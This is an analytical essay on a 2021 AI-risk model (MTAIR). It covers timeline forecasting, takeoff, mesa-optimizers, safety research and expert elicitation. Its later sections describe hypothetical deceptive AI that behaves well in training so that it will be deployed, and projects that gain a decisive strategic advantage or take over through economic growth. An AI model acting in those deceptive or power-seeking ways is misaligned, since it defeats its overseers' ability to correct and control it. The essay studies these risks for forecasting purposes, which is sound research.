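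The post also showed how some familiar opinions fit the model. People who think that deep learning will reach HLMI soon after it matches the brain's compute would put a high weight on the lifetime anchor and answer no to the "hard paths hypothesis", which holds that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. People who say that current methods can't scale to HLMI might answer yes to that hypothesis, because they think that nobody will assemble the right data. Or they might put a high weight on the evolutionary anchor and believe either that deep learning gets stuck where evolution did not, or that evolution was extremely lucky. The model usefully separates these three opinions, which people express in the same words. A modeller therefore can't fill in the nodes from an expert's public statements without asking which of the three the expert holds.

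### Estimating the date from past inventions

To avoid relying only on technical routes, the team also planned to estimate the arrival date from how long other big developments took. It simplified a method from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in $N$ trials and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives it a probability of $1/(N+2)$ on the next trial. Applied to AI research, which began as a field in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years. Almost nobody expects an ambitious research project to succeed that fast, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower starting probability based on comparable developments.

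The MTAIR team used two groups of comparable developments, or reference classes. The first consists of highly ambitious projects that scientists and engineers have seriously pursued. As examples, the team took nuclear energy (5 to 10 years of pursuit, counted as 8), a cure for cancer (50 years) and the internet (30 years). Two of the three succeeded, so the yearly rate of success is

$$\frac{2}{8 + 50 + 30} = \frac{2}{88} \approx 2.3\%.$$

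That would be the chance for a project about which you knew only that it belonged to this class. But the longer people work on HLMI without success, the harder it probably is. The team therefore planned to set the probability for each year to

$$P = \frac{1}{Y + m},$$

where $Y$ is the number of years of unsuccessful pursuit and $m$ is a constant. It chose $m$ so that, at the outset, success would have a 50% chance of coming within the time that the baseline rate suggests, here $1/0.023 \approx 44$ years. The formula makes this easy. The chance of still having failed after $n$ years is

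$$\frac{m}{m+1} \times \frac{m+1}{m+2} \times \dots \times \frac{m+n-1}{m+n} = \frac{m}{m+n},$$

which is one half when $n = m$, so $m = 44$. Counting from 1956, $Y$ is 66 for 2022, and the chance of HLMI in that year is $1/(66+44)$, or about 0.9%.

The second reference class contains events that transformed human work and civilisation. The team could think of only two, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Counting successes per year would make little sense because history has sped up so much, so the team counted doublings of the world economy instead. The economy doubled 2 to 10 times before the Agricultural Revolution, depending on when you start counting humans, and about 8 times between the two revolutions. Using 6 for the first period gives 2 transformations in 14 doublings, or about 14% per doubling. At 3% growth a year the economy doubles roughly every 23 years,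 and the team put the yearly rate at about 0.7%, which makes $m = 143$. $Y$ is the number of years since the Industrial Revolution ended, around 1840, so for 2022 it is 182 and the chance is $1/(182+143)$, or about 0.3%.

| | Ambitious projects | Transformative events |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance per year | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Start of pursuit | 1956 | 1840 |
| $m$ | 44 | 143 |
| $Y$ for 2022 | 66 | 182 |
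| Chance of HLMI in 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The team called its own example dubious, and the baseline depends heavily on which projects are included. Without the cancer project, the baseline would be 2 successes in 38 project-years, or 5.3%, more than twice as high, because cancer is the only failure on the list and supplies more than half of the years. The team did not make this recalculation. If you keep cancer and add fusion power, with about 70 years of pursuit and no working power plant, the baseline falls to 2 in 158, or 1.3%. All three lists look reasonable, but the highest baseline is four times the lowest.

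The forecast for 2022 changes much less. Leaving cancer out of the list lowers $m$ to 19 and makes the chance $1/85$, or 1.2%. Adding fusion raises $m$ to 79 and makes the chance $1/145$, or 0.7%. By 2022, 66 years of failure counted for as much as the choice of examples. Someone eliciting these inputs could therefore spend less effort on perfecting the list of projects than the spread in the baselines suggests.

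When a trial is one calendar year, the team's formula is a special case of Davidson's, with a first-year probability of about $1/m$. The team's example implies about 1/44, whereas Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thought it would be hard to justify anything above 1/50. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years, much longer than the team's two, and then lowered the estimate further because a list of successes leaves out the failures. For the transformative events, the team's 1/143 is close to Davidson's 1/130. But the team used its figure as the estimate, while Davidson used 1/130 as a ceiling, reasoning that AGI in particular is less likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative development of any kind.

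Carrying the team's first formula forward from 2022 to the end of 2036 gives about a 12% chance of HLMI, while Davidson's central first-year value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by the same date. The choice of trial matters about as much. When Davidson counted increases in compute instead of calendar years as trials, the central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, because compute was growing so quickly. The MTAIR team planned a similar switch for the case where hardware drives algorithmic progress. It noted that timelines could then become very long if compute growth levelled off, so an expert's answer about Moore's law would affect this forecast too. Davidson's final estimate, which combined several versions, was about 8% by 2036.

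Expectations have since changed a lot. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The reference-class formula could not have matched this change, because every year without HLMI lowers its estimate slightly, however much AI improves during that year. Davidson acknowledged this weakness. The method deliberately excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching, which Davidson noted some people consider the most important evidence.

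### Combining the forecasts

The team's third method did use evidence of progress. It extrapolated the rate of automation to 100%, and progress in the subfields of AI until enough of them reached human level. The difficulty is deciding how many are enough. If every subfield must reach human level, the forecast date depends on the one with the most cautious researchers. If half are enough, the model might forecast HLMI for a time when AI still can't do the other half of the work.

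The overall forecast is a weighted combination of three methods: the technical routes, the reference classes and the extrapolations. The team wanted to base the weights on which forecasting methods suit other technologies. Experts who believe that AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close could also adjust the forecast to make very early dates less likely. The adjustment should be smaller if AI research is prone to sudden jumps, since HLMI could then arrive with little warning.

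In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the software picks one of the methods, but only the technical routes indicate what kind of HLMI arrives first. Later modules require this information. The team had no way to supply it when a run used one of the other two methods, and asked readers for suggestions.

The way the model handles the routes also introduces two biases. The model dates HLMI by the earliest route to succeed. If the estimates for the routes contain independent errors, that will often be a route whose estimate is too early, which makes the forecast too early. Within each route, however, the date depends on the last requirement to be met, which will often be one whose estimate is too late. The team noted that the biases point in opposite directions, said it didn't know which was larger, and corrected neither.

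Whether the forecast tends to be too early or too late depends on how far the routes share their errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hardware and software for all seven routes will actually be ready in 2050, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. For a single route, the later of the two estimates averages 2055. If all the errors are independent, the earliest of the seven routes averages about 2043, so the bias towards early dates easily outweighs the bias towards late ones. If the routes share their errors, they all give the same date, so the earliest still averages 2055.

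In MTAIR, all the routes use the same forecast of available compute, and several use the same anchors, but the software for brain emulation has little to do with the software for evolution. So the direction of the bias depends on how errors are correlated between routes, which experts don't reveal when they answer one node at a time.

### Placeholders and gaps

The inputs to these two modules had very different standing in 2021:

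| Basis of the input | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data or earlier reports | Current price of compute; cost of the largest AI project; number of neurons in the brain; Cotra's anchors; Davidson's method |
| Rough placeholders | The three ambitious projects; the number of early economic doublings; 1% of national output for a government project; the rate at which new methods appear |
| Left for discussion and elicitation | The chance that a new method reaches HLMI in a given year |
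| Relations the team could not yet model | Software for the hybrid route; training time that does not grow in proportion to task length |

Several important inputs don't fit neatly into the table, including the end of Moore's law, growth after it, and the weights on the anchors. The team described these as uncertain or disputed but did not publish values, for which experts would be the obvious source.

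The route for other methods needs two numbers: how often a new method appears, and how likely it is to lead to HLMI. For the first, the team counted about six plausible methods in the 65 years since 1956, which gives about 9% a year. It thought that other ways of dividing up the field would change the count by at most a factor of about two. Across that range, the chance of at least one new method in the next decade is 38% with 3 methods, 62% with 6 and 87% with 12. The calculation also treats each year as independent of the last, which the team considered questionable. For the second number, the team suggested taking the average chance of the other six routes, perhaps with a 20-year delay while the new method scales up, and expected "further discussion and elicitation" to help. But it would be odd to ask an expert directly about a method that nobody can describe.

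For the hybrid route, the team could adjust the hardware requirement from deep learning but didn't know how to model the software. As a stopgap, it made the software more likely if intelligence is easy to improve, and less likely the more an expert accepts the bitter lesson. A reader objected that symbolic methods needn't be hand-crafted, since a program could build a huge symbolic model from raw data on its own, which would fit the bitter lesson. A team member agreed but thought symbolic methods and the bitter lesson often conflict in practice. An expert who has such programs in mind should therefore ignore the link between the bitter lesson and hybrid software, but the model would apply it anyway. The team had the same problem modeling software for the cognitive-science route, and asked for ideas there too.

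Some proposals combine routes to advanced AI. A reader described training a neural network to predict recordings of human brain activity, hoping it would learn some of the brain's algorithms. This is partly deep learning and partly brain emulation. A team member answered that it belonged under other methods, but admitted that the model didn't handle combinations well.

The hardest gap to work around concerns training time, because three of the five anchors depend on it. The model has a node for whether training time grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon and the length of the task. If it does, the calculation goes ahead as described. The team gave an intuitive reason to think it doesn't. Writing a 1,000-page book might take 100 times as long as writing a 10-page one, but learning to write it presumably doesn't take 100 times as much training. If that is right, all three anchors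 could be far too high. The team was uncertain how to model the relationship in that case, so the model has no formula to apply if an expert answers no.

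## The parts of the model on takeoff, safety research and catastrophe

Once a run of the MTAIR model has produced a date and a type of HLMI, the later modules model what happens next. One route through them covers, in order, how quickly AI improves around and after HLMI, whether the system has learned the goal its developers intended, whether safety research can correct the system if it hasn't, and whether a catastrophe follows. The 2021 posts on these modules describe the logic in detail but contain very few numbers.

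### How AI takes off

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the team describes "takeoff", the transition from HLMI or slightly weaker AI to superintelligent AI, with four outputs:

- Will there be an intelligence explosion, steep enough that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range?
- Will capabilities jump suddenly on the way to HLMI or just after it, without self-improvement (a discontinuity)?
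- How fast will the world economy grow once HLMI has matured?
- Will many comparably powerful systems share HLMI capabilities, or will a few systems hold them?

As the team reads them, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity and a few dominant systems. Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a discontinuity, but expects the economy to double every few weeks or months.

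The model uses a logical rule to determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. On the software path, one happens if HLMI arrives and three answers from the analogies module are favourable: improvements don't become much harder, there is no upper limit just above the human level, and progress depends mainly on existing intelligence. If an expert gives each of the three a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance of an explosion by this path is about 34% once HLMI exists. On the hardware path, HLMI systems design better hardware, which runs more HLMI systems. The team acknowledged that an explosion might need software and hardware progress together, which the model didn't capture.

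If there is an explosion, the model makes economic growth roughly hyperbolic, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, the economy settles into a new, faster rate of growth. To estimate that rate, the team planned to start with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which on their own would suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks, and then adjust for how hard intelligence is to improve. The result would be a lognormal distribution, which can span several orders of magnitude. The team hadn't finished this calculation, and the post gives neither the distribution's centre nor its width.

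The discontinuity module uses placeholder numbers for how many breakthroughs HLMI still needs. If it needs only a few, the last one probably accounts for a large part of the remaining progress, so a jump is more likely. The team tentatively defined "few" as 0–2 new paradigms and 0–9 smaller breakthroughs, "intermediate" as 3–9 paradigms and 10–100 smaller breakthroughs, and a "huge number" as more than 10 paradigms and more than 100 smaller breakthroughs. It based these bands on a rough count of three paradigms in the history of AI and maybe ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It hadn't settled on a definition of a fundamental breakthrough.

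The missing definition could reverse an expert's answer. The post cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who listed four conceptual breakthroughs that HLMI still needed. If these are smaller breakthroughs, four counts as "few" and makes a jump more likely, but if they are paradigms, four counts as "intermediate" and makes a jump less likely. The team thought Russell's four were more fundamental than its own smaller breakthroughs and that each might correspond to a series of them.

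Another node concerns whether, if computing power is the last thing missing for HLMI, a system with slightly less of it would be much less capable. The model used a fixed likelihood for each type of HLMI, but the post doesn't give the values. The team pointed out that "capable" is ambiguous. More compute might raise a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like steady progress. But if the larger model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, it might be able to run a company while the smaller one can only write news articles. An expert would therefore answer no if they judged capability by test scores, but yes if they judged it by economic usefulness.

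### Whether the system learns the wrong goal

Training can produce a program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its developers trained it for. The team's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* gives the example of an algorithm meant to find the shortest path through any maze. If all the doors in the training mazes are red, including the exit, the algorithm may learn to head for the next red door instead.

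In the model, HLMI has an "inner alignment failure" only if four things are true:

1. HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer behaves as intended in training, but its goal leads it astray in other settings.
3. The flaw is serious enough that people can't count on the system to accept correction.
4. The developers fail to stop its deployment.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. An expert who gives every step an 80% chance ends up with a 41% chance of the overall failure, and one who gives every step a 50% chance ends up with 6%.

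For the first step, the team used a naive Bayes classifier like the ones in the analogies module. The evidence comes from current machine learning, firms within economies, and humans as products of natural selection. The expert also has to supply a starting probability that an optimizing system contains a mesa-optimizer, as if they knew only the definition. The model combines this evidence with a separate argument from first principles, but the post doesn't give a rule for doing so. The second step uses a similar classifier.

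The third step depends heavily on deception. A deceptive system behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it, then stops once they have. To do this, it has to represent its developers' goal and act on that representation, which the team called "modeling". In the alternative, "internalization", training gradually makes the goal the system's own. The model compares the two with a likelihood ratio, and a "reduction factor" for safety research makes modeling less likely.

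An expert could easily misjudge the effect of such a factor. The post doesn't give values for any of the ratios or factors, but suppose modeling is three times as likely as internalization, so that its probability is 75%. Research with a reduction factor of 2 would cut the ratio to 1.5 and the probability only to 60%. The direction is also easy to confuse. The team said that the factor for transparency tools, which help developers see what a system is doing internally, could be below 1 if deceptive systems exploited the tools' weaknesses, and that this would increase the danger. If the same convention applies here, an expert who enters 0.5 to mean "halves the danger" would double the ratio from 3 to 6 and raise the probability from 75% to 86%.

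### Whether safety research succeeds in time

The team warned that its model of safety research was much less finished than the other parts. It had modelled one research programme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in some detail. IDA aims to build capable AI in steps, with a team of weaker aligned systems helping to train each stronger one.

The model counts IDA as successful only if three conditions hold. The research must be ready before HLMI, the method must be competitive with less safe ones, and any system that performs perfectly on the training objective must at least be trying to do what its overseers want. To be competitive, IDA has to be affordable to train, efficient to run and able to reach any level of capability. For the first condition, the model compares the year when the research would be sufficient with the year when HLMI arrives. It adds some extra time if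 a "fire alarm" makes people speed up safety work in the last years before HLMI. The team was unsure how to estimate how long a research programme takes and asked readers for help.

The team modelled other programmes with even less structure. For a theoretical programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on "highly reliable agent designs", the team found that people disagreed about what the debate was about, and it used a simple substitute with nodes for whether the research is possible, how difficult it is and whether it can finish in time. Transparency research can support several other programmes, so the team couldn't fit it into a separate path. Instead, it put a few nodes for transparency in the mesa-optimizer module. Several more programmes had no model.

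The discussion of safety research included some figures, but only as an example of the input the team wanted from researchers. The team described an imaginary programme with a 5% chance of producing a workable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within 20, rising to 20% and 30% with more resources. A researcher working on the safety of brain-like AI replied with a real description but no probabilities. The researcher thought the value of this work depended mostly on whether HLMI would resemble the brain's learning algorithms, and much less on when HLMI arrived. A team member agreed that calendar time often isn't the most useful way to describe a research timeline. However, the model's test for IDA compares calendar dates.

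### From misaligned HLMI to catastrophe

The model's outcome is "Misaligned HLMI" if HLMI arrives, nobody has found a way to align it in advance, and people can't correct its course afterwards. Correction is harder if takeoff is fast, which leaves less time to notice problems, or if the system is deceptive and hides them. People might still recover if AI systems close to HLMI advance safety research faster than they advance capabilities.

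What happens next depends on whether any project gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), enough power to neutralise any potential opposition. A project includes both the HLMI and the people who can direct it, and could be a team in a company, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue actor. The advantage might go to a coalition, to the first HLMI before it has competitors, or to one HLMI among several. Governments, laws and other AI systems might prevent any project from gaining a DSA.

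The team described a way to calculate whether a project could reach a DSA through economic takeover, by outgrowing the rest of the world. As an invented example, suppose a project accounts for 0.1% of world output when it reaches HLMI, then doubles its output every month while the rest of the world's output stays constant. After about ten months, it produces more than half of world output, the team's threshold for takeover. If its lead over its rivals lasts longer than that, the project achieves a takeover in the model. With a doubling time of one year, it would need a lead of about ten years. The team gave no figures for the length of the lead.

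The team treated this calculation as a lower bound on the probability of a DSA, because a project might achieve one with much less than half the world's output. Hitler, for instance, took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first owning most of its economy. The team meant a separate node to cover manipulation and the seizure of resources or new technologies.

If no project gains a DSA, humanity can still lose control in three ways:

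- In a "slow-rolling catastrophe", misaligned systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want until civilisation is irreversibly off course.
- In a "correlated automation failure", many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans.
- In "extreme Moloch", HLMI helps people pursue what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value.

The first two require misaligned HLMI and probably a society that depends on AI, while the third requires neither. The team connected these conditions with yes-or-no logic but said this was more binary than it thought justified. The model also left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds where some HLMI systems are aligned and others aren't.

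### What an expert would have to judge

The node "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" covers the case where a project does gain a DSA. Its value follows from an AND gate, so an expert wouldn't enter a probability for it directly. But calculating it requires at least three judgments:

- How likely is it that the leading project could achieve a DSA, despite governments and other opposition?
- If it could, how likely is it to try, either because its HLMI seeks influence or because its members direct an obedient HLMI to do so?
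- If it succeeds, how likely is it to be misaligned in a way that would cause an existential catastrophe?

The condition in the third question can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an expert answers 40% and 50% to the first two questions, which makes a successful bid for power 20% likely. If the expert thinks 70% of the projects that succeed would be misaligned, the chance of catastrophe is 14%. Using the share of all leading projects that would be misaligned, say 30%, would wrongly give 6%. The share is higher among projects that succeed because an HLMI that seeks influence is more likely both to try to seize power and to be misaligned.

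Even an expert who keeps track of the conditions could misread the node. It covers both an AI with bad goals and an HLMI that faithfully serves people who would cause a catastrophe, but its name suggests only the first, so a specialist in technical alignment might leave out the second. The team describes these people as "misaligned with humanity or morality", which combines two standards that can conflict, because a project might do what most people want and still do something the expert considers deeply wrong.

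It's also unclear how certain existential catastrophe has to be for an outcome to count as a failure. The team introduced its failure modes as states from which existential catastrophe is very likely, but its rule for this node assumes that a misaligned project with a DSA will cause one. An expert who thinks such a project might later collapse or change its aims could reasonably count it as a failure under the first description but not the second.

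### What the team had quantified

The table below, based on the posts, is an inventory of the whole model as it stood in 2021. Where it lists a formula or logical rule, the team didn't necessarily have values to put into it.

| Module | Output | State of quantification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | Answers to four questions | Formula for two of them, without published likelihoods | Naive Bayes classifiers |
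| Hardware and paths to HLMI | Compute by year; date and type of HLMI | Formulas, some data, placeholders and gaps | Worked reference-class figures; no software model for some routes |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes or no | Logical rule | Conditions for the software and hardware paths |
| Discontinuity | Yes or no | Placeholders; some likelihoods without published values | Tentative bands for breakthroughs |
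| Takeoff speed | Economic growth rate | Planned distribution | Lognormal estimate not yet made |
| Distribution of HLMI | Many systems or few | Description only | List of factors without weights |
| Learned optimization | Inner alignment failure, yes or no | Logical rule and partial formulas, without values | Classifiers, likelihood ratios and reduction factors |
| Safety research | Success of each programme | Partial rules, with programmes missing | Comparison of dates for IDA; the team's warning |
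| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes or no | One outlined calculation with one threshold | 50% of world output |
| Misaligned HLMI and catastrophes | Yes or no | Logical rules | AND gates and lists of conditions |

When a reader suggested an interactive version that would let people enter their own numbers, Englander replied that the team had already built a dashboard that did this and recalculated the results. The team hadn't shown it because the posts dealt mainly with the qualitative phase. The dashboard is evidence that the model could calculate results, but much of the quantitative work and the formal elicitation still lay ahead, so it doesn't show that the team had chosen values for most of the model's nodes, let alone obtained them from outside experts.

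Outsiders can't easily check the values in the software. The team had hoped to share the model files once all the posts were out, "if not publicly, at least on request", and a later comment described the model as available privately. After the 2022 report appeared, a reader asked for an expandable version or a legible image of the full diagram because they couldn't find either in the posts or the report. Analytica's case study shows parts of the diagram but doesn't link to the files, and there is no sign that the team has released them publicly since. The smaller 2023 model is easier to inspect because *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* includes a public link for running it.

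## Why the team wanted to study concepts before asking for probabilities

Many nodes still lacked values, but in the last post of its 2021 series, the MTAIR team explained why it wanted to study how experts understood the concepts before asking them for probabilities. It thought experts might understand the terms differently, disagree about how the claims fit together or reject some of the questions, any of which would make their probabilities hard to interpret. So it designed a task in which experts sort cards and talk about what the words on them mean.

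### When experts don't share a model

The team had no objection to node-by-node elicitation in a field that agrees on what the uncertainties are and how they connect. Many elicitation projects ask concrete questions that events will soon answer, or ask people what they prefer among outcomes that everyone understands. Most questions in the MTAIR model are of neither kind, so the team wanted to understand the debates rather than find a "correct" answer. It especially wanted to find out which disagreements were about numbers and which were more fundamental.

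As an example of a disagreement about numbers, the team imagined one expert who is 50% confident that superintelligent AI will exist by 2030 and another who is 90% confident that it won't exist before 2050. The second expert must think the chance of it existing by 2030 is at most 10%, so the two can compare their answers directly.

The team illustrated a deeper disagreement with three statements: AI will be aligned by default, the space of possible machine-learning minds contains at least some misaligned ones, and vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned. The first is about the systems developers will actually build, while the other two are about all the systems that could exist, so the three don't form a single scale from optimism to pessimism. Someone could believe all three if they thought that ordinary training reliably finds the rare aligned systems. A single node called "AI is aligned"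 would mix up answers to different questions.

Numbers can also hide an expert's objection to the diagram itself. In a hypothetical model, catastrophe happens only if HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer (a learned program with its own goal). One expert thinks a mesa-optimizer is 10% likely and would lead to catastrophe half the time, so the model puts the expert's risk estimate at 5%. But the expert's real estimate is 40%, because they mostly fear that developers will choose a bad goal and the system will learn it perfectly. Averaging in this expert's answers lowers the group's estimate, even though the expert is pessimistic.

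The modeller could add the missing route, but another expert might deny that it exists, and their answers can't be averaged without an agreed diagram. Changing the structure late also takes a lot of work. In a separate forum discussion, a team member pointed out that if an independence assumption in a Bayesian network turns out to be wrong, the modeller has to redo large parts of the network. Analytica is more flexible and allows separate versions of a node for different viewpoints, but the modeller still has to learn what those viewpoints are.

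Later research gives the team's worry some support. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI. In the debate about existential risk, the two sides disagreed about causes and forecasts more often, and about facts less often, than the mix of premises would predict. A disagreement about causes often means that people would draw different arrows, the problem the team had in mind. The standard method can more easily handle a disagreement about a forecast, as long as both sides mean the same thing by the question.

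### One term, several questions

Before collecting numbers, the team wanted to be sure that all respondents understood each question as the modeller meant it. Its first example was the arrival date of HLMI. Asking for a date is unhelpful if respondents have different ideas of what HLMI is or don't accept it as a valid concept.

The team had already published a definition that a survey could include. This would help respondents who don't know the term, but not those who think the concept is flawed. The definition refers to almost all economically relevant tasks, and the list of such tasks changes as machines take over some and people move to others. An expert who thinks the threshold will keep moving may have clear expectations about AI but no date to give. If the survey requires a date, the expert might enter 2200, and the modeller would wrongly conclude that the expert expects slow progress.

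The second example was the question "will mesa-optimizers emerge". Researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimizer, so their answers aren't all about the same claim. One might count any learned program that behaves as if it had a goal, while another might count only programs that explicitly represent a goal and search for ways to reach it. Ten experts with identical expectations about future AI might all give 90% under the loose definition and 30% under the strict one. If five of them had the loose definition in mind and five the strict one, the survey would show two opposing camps and an average of 60%, which none of them would give under either definition.

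The same confusion can make people seem to agree. Suppose two experts both answer 60%, but one is using the strict definition and the other the loose one. Every program that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one, so the first expert must give the loose version at least 60%, and probably much more.

The team also expected bias from who answers. People who aren't already concerned about mesa-optimizers probably can't give a useful answer, because the term is unclear to them. Suppose 100 machine-learning researchers receive a survey. The 20 who follow the debate give an average of 70%, and the other 80 skip the question. If those 80 would have averaged 30% after a good explanation, the average for the whole group would have been 38% instead of the published 70%.

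*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that could detect this kind of gap. Participants rated their familiarity with AI safety and machine learning concepts, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The safety concepts ranged from the alignment problem to specialist terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such ratings would separate the 20 researchers from the 80, but wouldn't show whether two people who both know a term well use it differently.

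Modellers can also respond to ambiguity by asking narrower questions. Jakub Krys, who works on quantitative models of AI risk, has found that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. But he worries that a broad question about total risk would be worse, because experts might imagine very different scenarios. This is a good argument for breaking "will mesa-optimizers emerge" into smaller questions, such as whether HLMI will search explicitly for ways to reach a goal and whether it will pursue unintended goals outside training. But someone has to talk to the experts first to find out where their interpretations differ, so that the modeller can choose the right smaller questions.

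### Decisions that can't wait

The team accepted that people who fund or regulate AI have to act before researchers agree on what their terms mean. It called long-term AI forecasts extremely unreliable but said that anyone who makes a relevant decision has already implicitly assigned probabilities. One reader of the post thought that the confusion made elicitation more urgent. The reader argued that AI risk depends more on expert testimony than many fields do, even though it is still unclear who the experts are, and that mapping researchers' beliefs would give people better grounds for discussion even if it settled nothing. A team member strongly agreed that it was particularly important to do elicitations well.

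People who have to make a decision have good reason to want a number, but averaging answers to different questions doesn't give them a good one. How much the confusion matters depends on the decision. For example, the ten experts give mesa-optimizers 90% under one definition and 30% under the other. If a funder would support research on them at any probability above 10%, both definitions lead to the same choice, and the funder needn't wait for the term to be clarified. If the funder's threshold is 50%, the choice depends on the definition.

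This suggests a compromise in which a project collects rough probabilities early, checks which unclear terms might change a decision, and studies those terms in depth. Decision analysts often go back and forth between using numbers to find weak points in a model and fixing them through discussion. The team's case for conceptual work is therefore stronger for nodes with a large effect on the result than as a general rule for the whole diagram.

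The forum essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes another way to use numbers to learn about concepts. It agrees with the team that experts on emerging technologies disagree about causal mechanisms as well as probabilities, and adds that almost anyone finds it hard to express beliefs as probabilities. It suggests looking for pairs of questions where the answer to one should change your answer to the other. If learning that HLMI will arrive by 2035 would double one expert's estimate of catastrophe and leave another's unchanged, the modeller has found a difference in how they think, even if they started with the same estimate. But the method still requires both experts to mean the same thing by "HLMI".

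The team also wanted decision-makers to treat unresolved debates as a form of uncertainty. If you think two rival models are equally plausible, and they give a 5% and a 40% risk of catastrophe, your overall estimate should be 22.5%. Finding out which model is right could change that estimate far more than slightly improving either model's inputs. A single diagram with averaged nodes would not show this.

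### Sorting cards

The team's alternative was a pile sort, a method that anthropologists and sociologists use to study how people organise a subject in their minds. The team chose it because participants could discuss terms without having a structure forced on them. Manheim designed the pile sort with Julie Marble and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the researchers named in the grant application.

The participant sees a board of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety. In the sample prompt, the interviewer asks them to group the cards "in a way that seems useful for understanding what the terms are" and invites them to talk about their reasons and uncertainties as they sort, and to create cards for anything missing. The interviewer encourages the participant to duplicate a card if its term belongs in more than one group.

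During the sort, the interviewer asks how the participant understands a term, why certain cards are together, how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. The last question can help distinguish an expert's own view from the one they consider standard. If a participant puts "mesa-optimizer" beside "natural selection" but says that most colleagues would put it beside "deception", the interviewer learns two ways of understanding the term.

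Each session produces the interviewer's notes on key questions and uncertainties, and the final arrangement of the board. The team planned to compare these across experts to see whether and where their conceptual models conflicted. It was also considering other elicitation methods.

When the post appeared, the team was still testing its methods internally and hadn't used them with outside experts. Internal tests can show whether the prompt is clear and the board works. They are much less likely to reveal misunderstandings about the model, because the participants have spent months using its vocabulary.

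An easier check was possible for the nodes the team had already written. Before surveying 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked six people from AI research, policy and industry to complete the whole questionnaire while thinking aloud. It then revised its thresholds for the severity of harm and confirmed that people could understand its description of efforts to reduce the risks. This kind of test finds badly worded questions, but it starts from questions someone has already chosen. A pile sort can also turn up concepts the modeller has left out. MTAIR could have used pile sorts for disputed areas and thinking aloud for finished nodes.

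Either check takes more of the experts' time, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions a general scarcity of experts. Sorting cards, for example, leaves them less time to estimate probabilities.

### Counting the piles

Researchers usually analyse a pile sort by counting how many participants put each pair of terms in the same pile. In an invented example, ten people sort four cards: "mesa-optimizer", "deception", "gradient descent" (the usual procedure for training neural networks) and "natural selection". Five people put mesa-optimizer with deception, and gradient descent with natural selection. Four put mesa-optimizer, gradient descent and natural selection together and leave deception on its own. One puts mesa-optimizer with deception and leaves the other two cards separate. The counts are:

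| | Mesa-optimizer | Deception | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mesa-optimizer** | – | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **Deception** | 6 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Gradient descent** | 4 | 0 | – | 9 |
| **Natural selection** | 4 | 0 | 9 | – |

Nine of the ten participants put gradient descent and natural selection together, perhaps because both optimise something. Six associate mesa-optimizer with a danger, and four with optimisation. With more cards, software can group terms that often appear together, or place them close to each other on a map.

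The analyst can also compare people by counting how many pairs of cards they sort the same way. Four cards make six pairs, and each person either puts a pair together or keeps it apart. Two people from the group of five agree on all six pairs. Someone from that group and someone from the group of four agree on only three. The other three pairs all include mesa-optimizer, so a modeller would know to ask about that term.

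This analysis assumes that each card ends up in one pile, but the MTAIR task allows copies. Suppose all ten people put one copy of mesa-optimizer with deception and another with gradient descent and natural selection. Mesa-optimizer has a count of 10 with each of the other three terms, while deception and gradient descent have 0 with each other. A map can't show this properly, since it would have to put mesa-optimizer right next to two terms that are far apart.

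Counting each copy as half a card doesn't solve the problem, because complete agreement that a term belongs in two groups would look the same as an even split over which one it belongs in. If every participant put one copy of mesa-optimizer with deception and another with gradient descent, the term would get a count of 5 with each. It would get the same counts if nobody used copies and half the participants put it in each group.

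Cards that participants add cause a similar problem. If three participants add "corporation" and all put it with natural selection, the analyst could report this as three out of three or as three out of ten, though the other seven never had the chance to place it. Giving the new card to later participants would help, but participants would then sort different sets, and the interviewer would be introducing some experts' ideas to others.

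The discussion may also affect the result, since a participant may move a card after the interviewer asks about it. Two people may make the same pile for different reasons. One might put mesa-optimizer with deception because they think mesa-optimizers are deceptive by definition, and another because both are problems that safety researchers study. The table would show agreement, and readers would need the notes to see that the two experts mean different things.

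The team recognised that existing methods of analysis were mostly for clearer questions and simpler card sorts. It hadn't worked out how to summarise or present its results except through long qualitative discussions. Those are manageable for a few interviews but become hard to compare as the number grows. A board with 30 cards also has 435 pairs. One option would be to use the counts only to find surprising pairs, then read what participants said about them.

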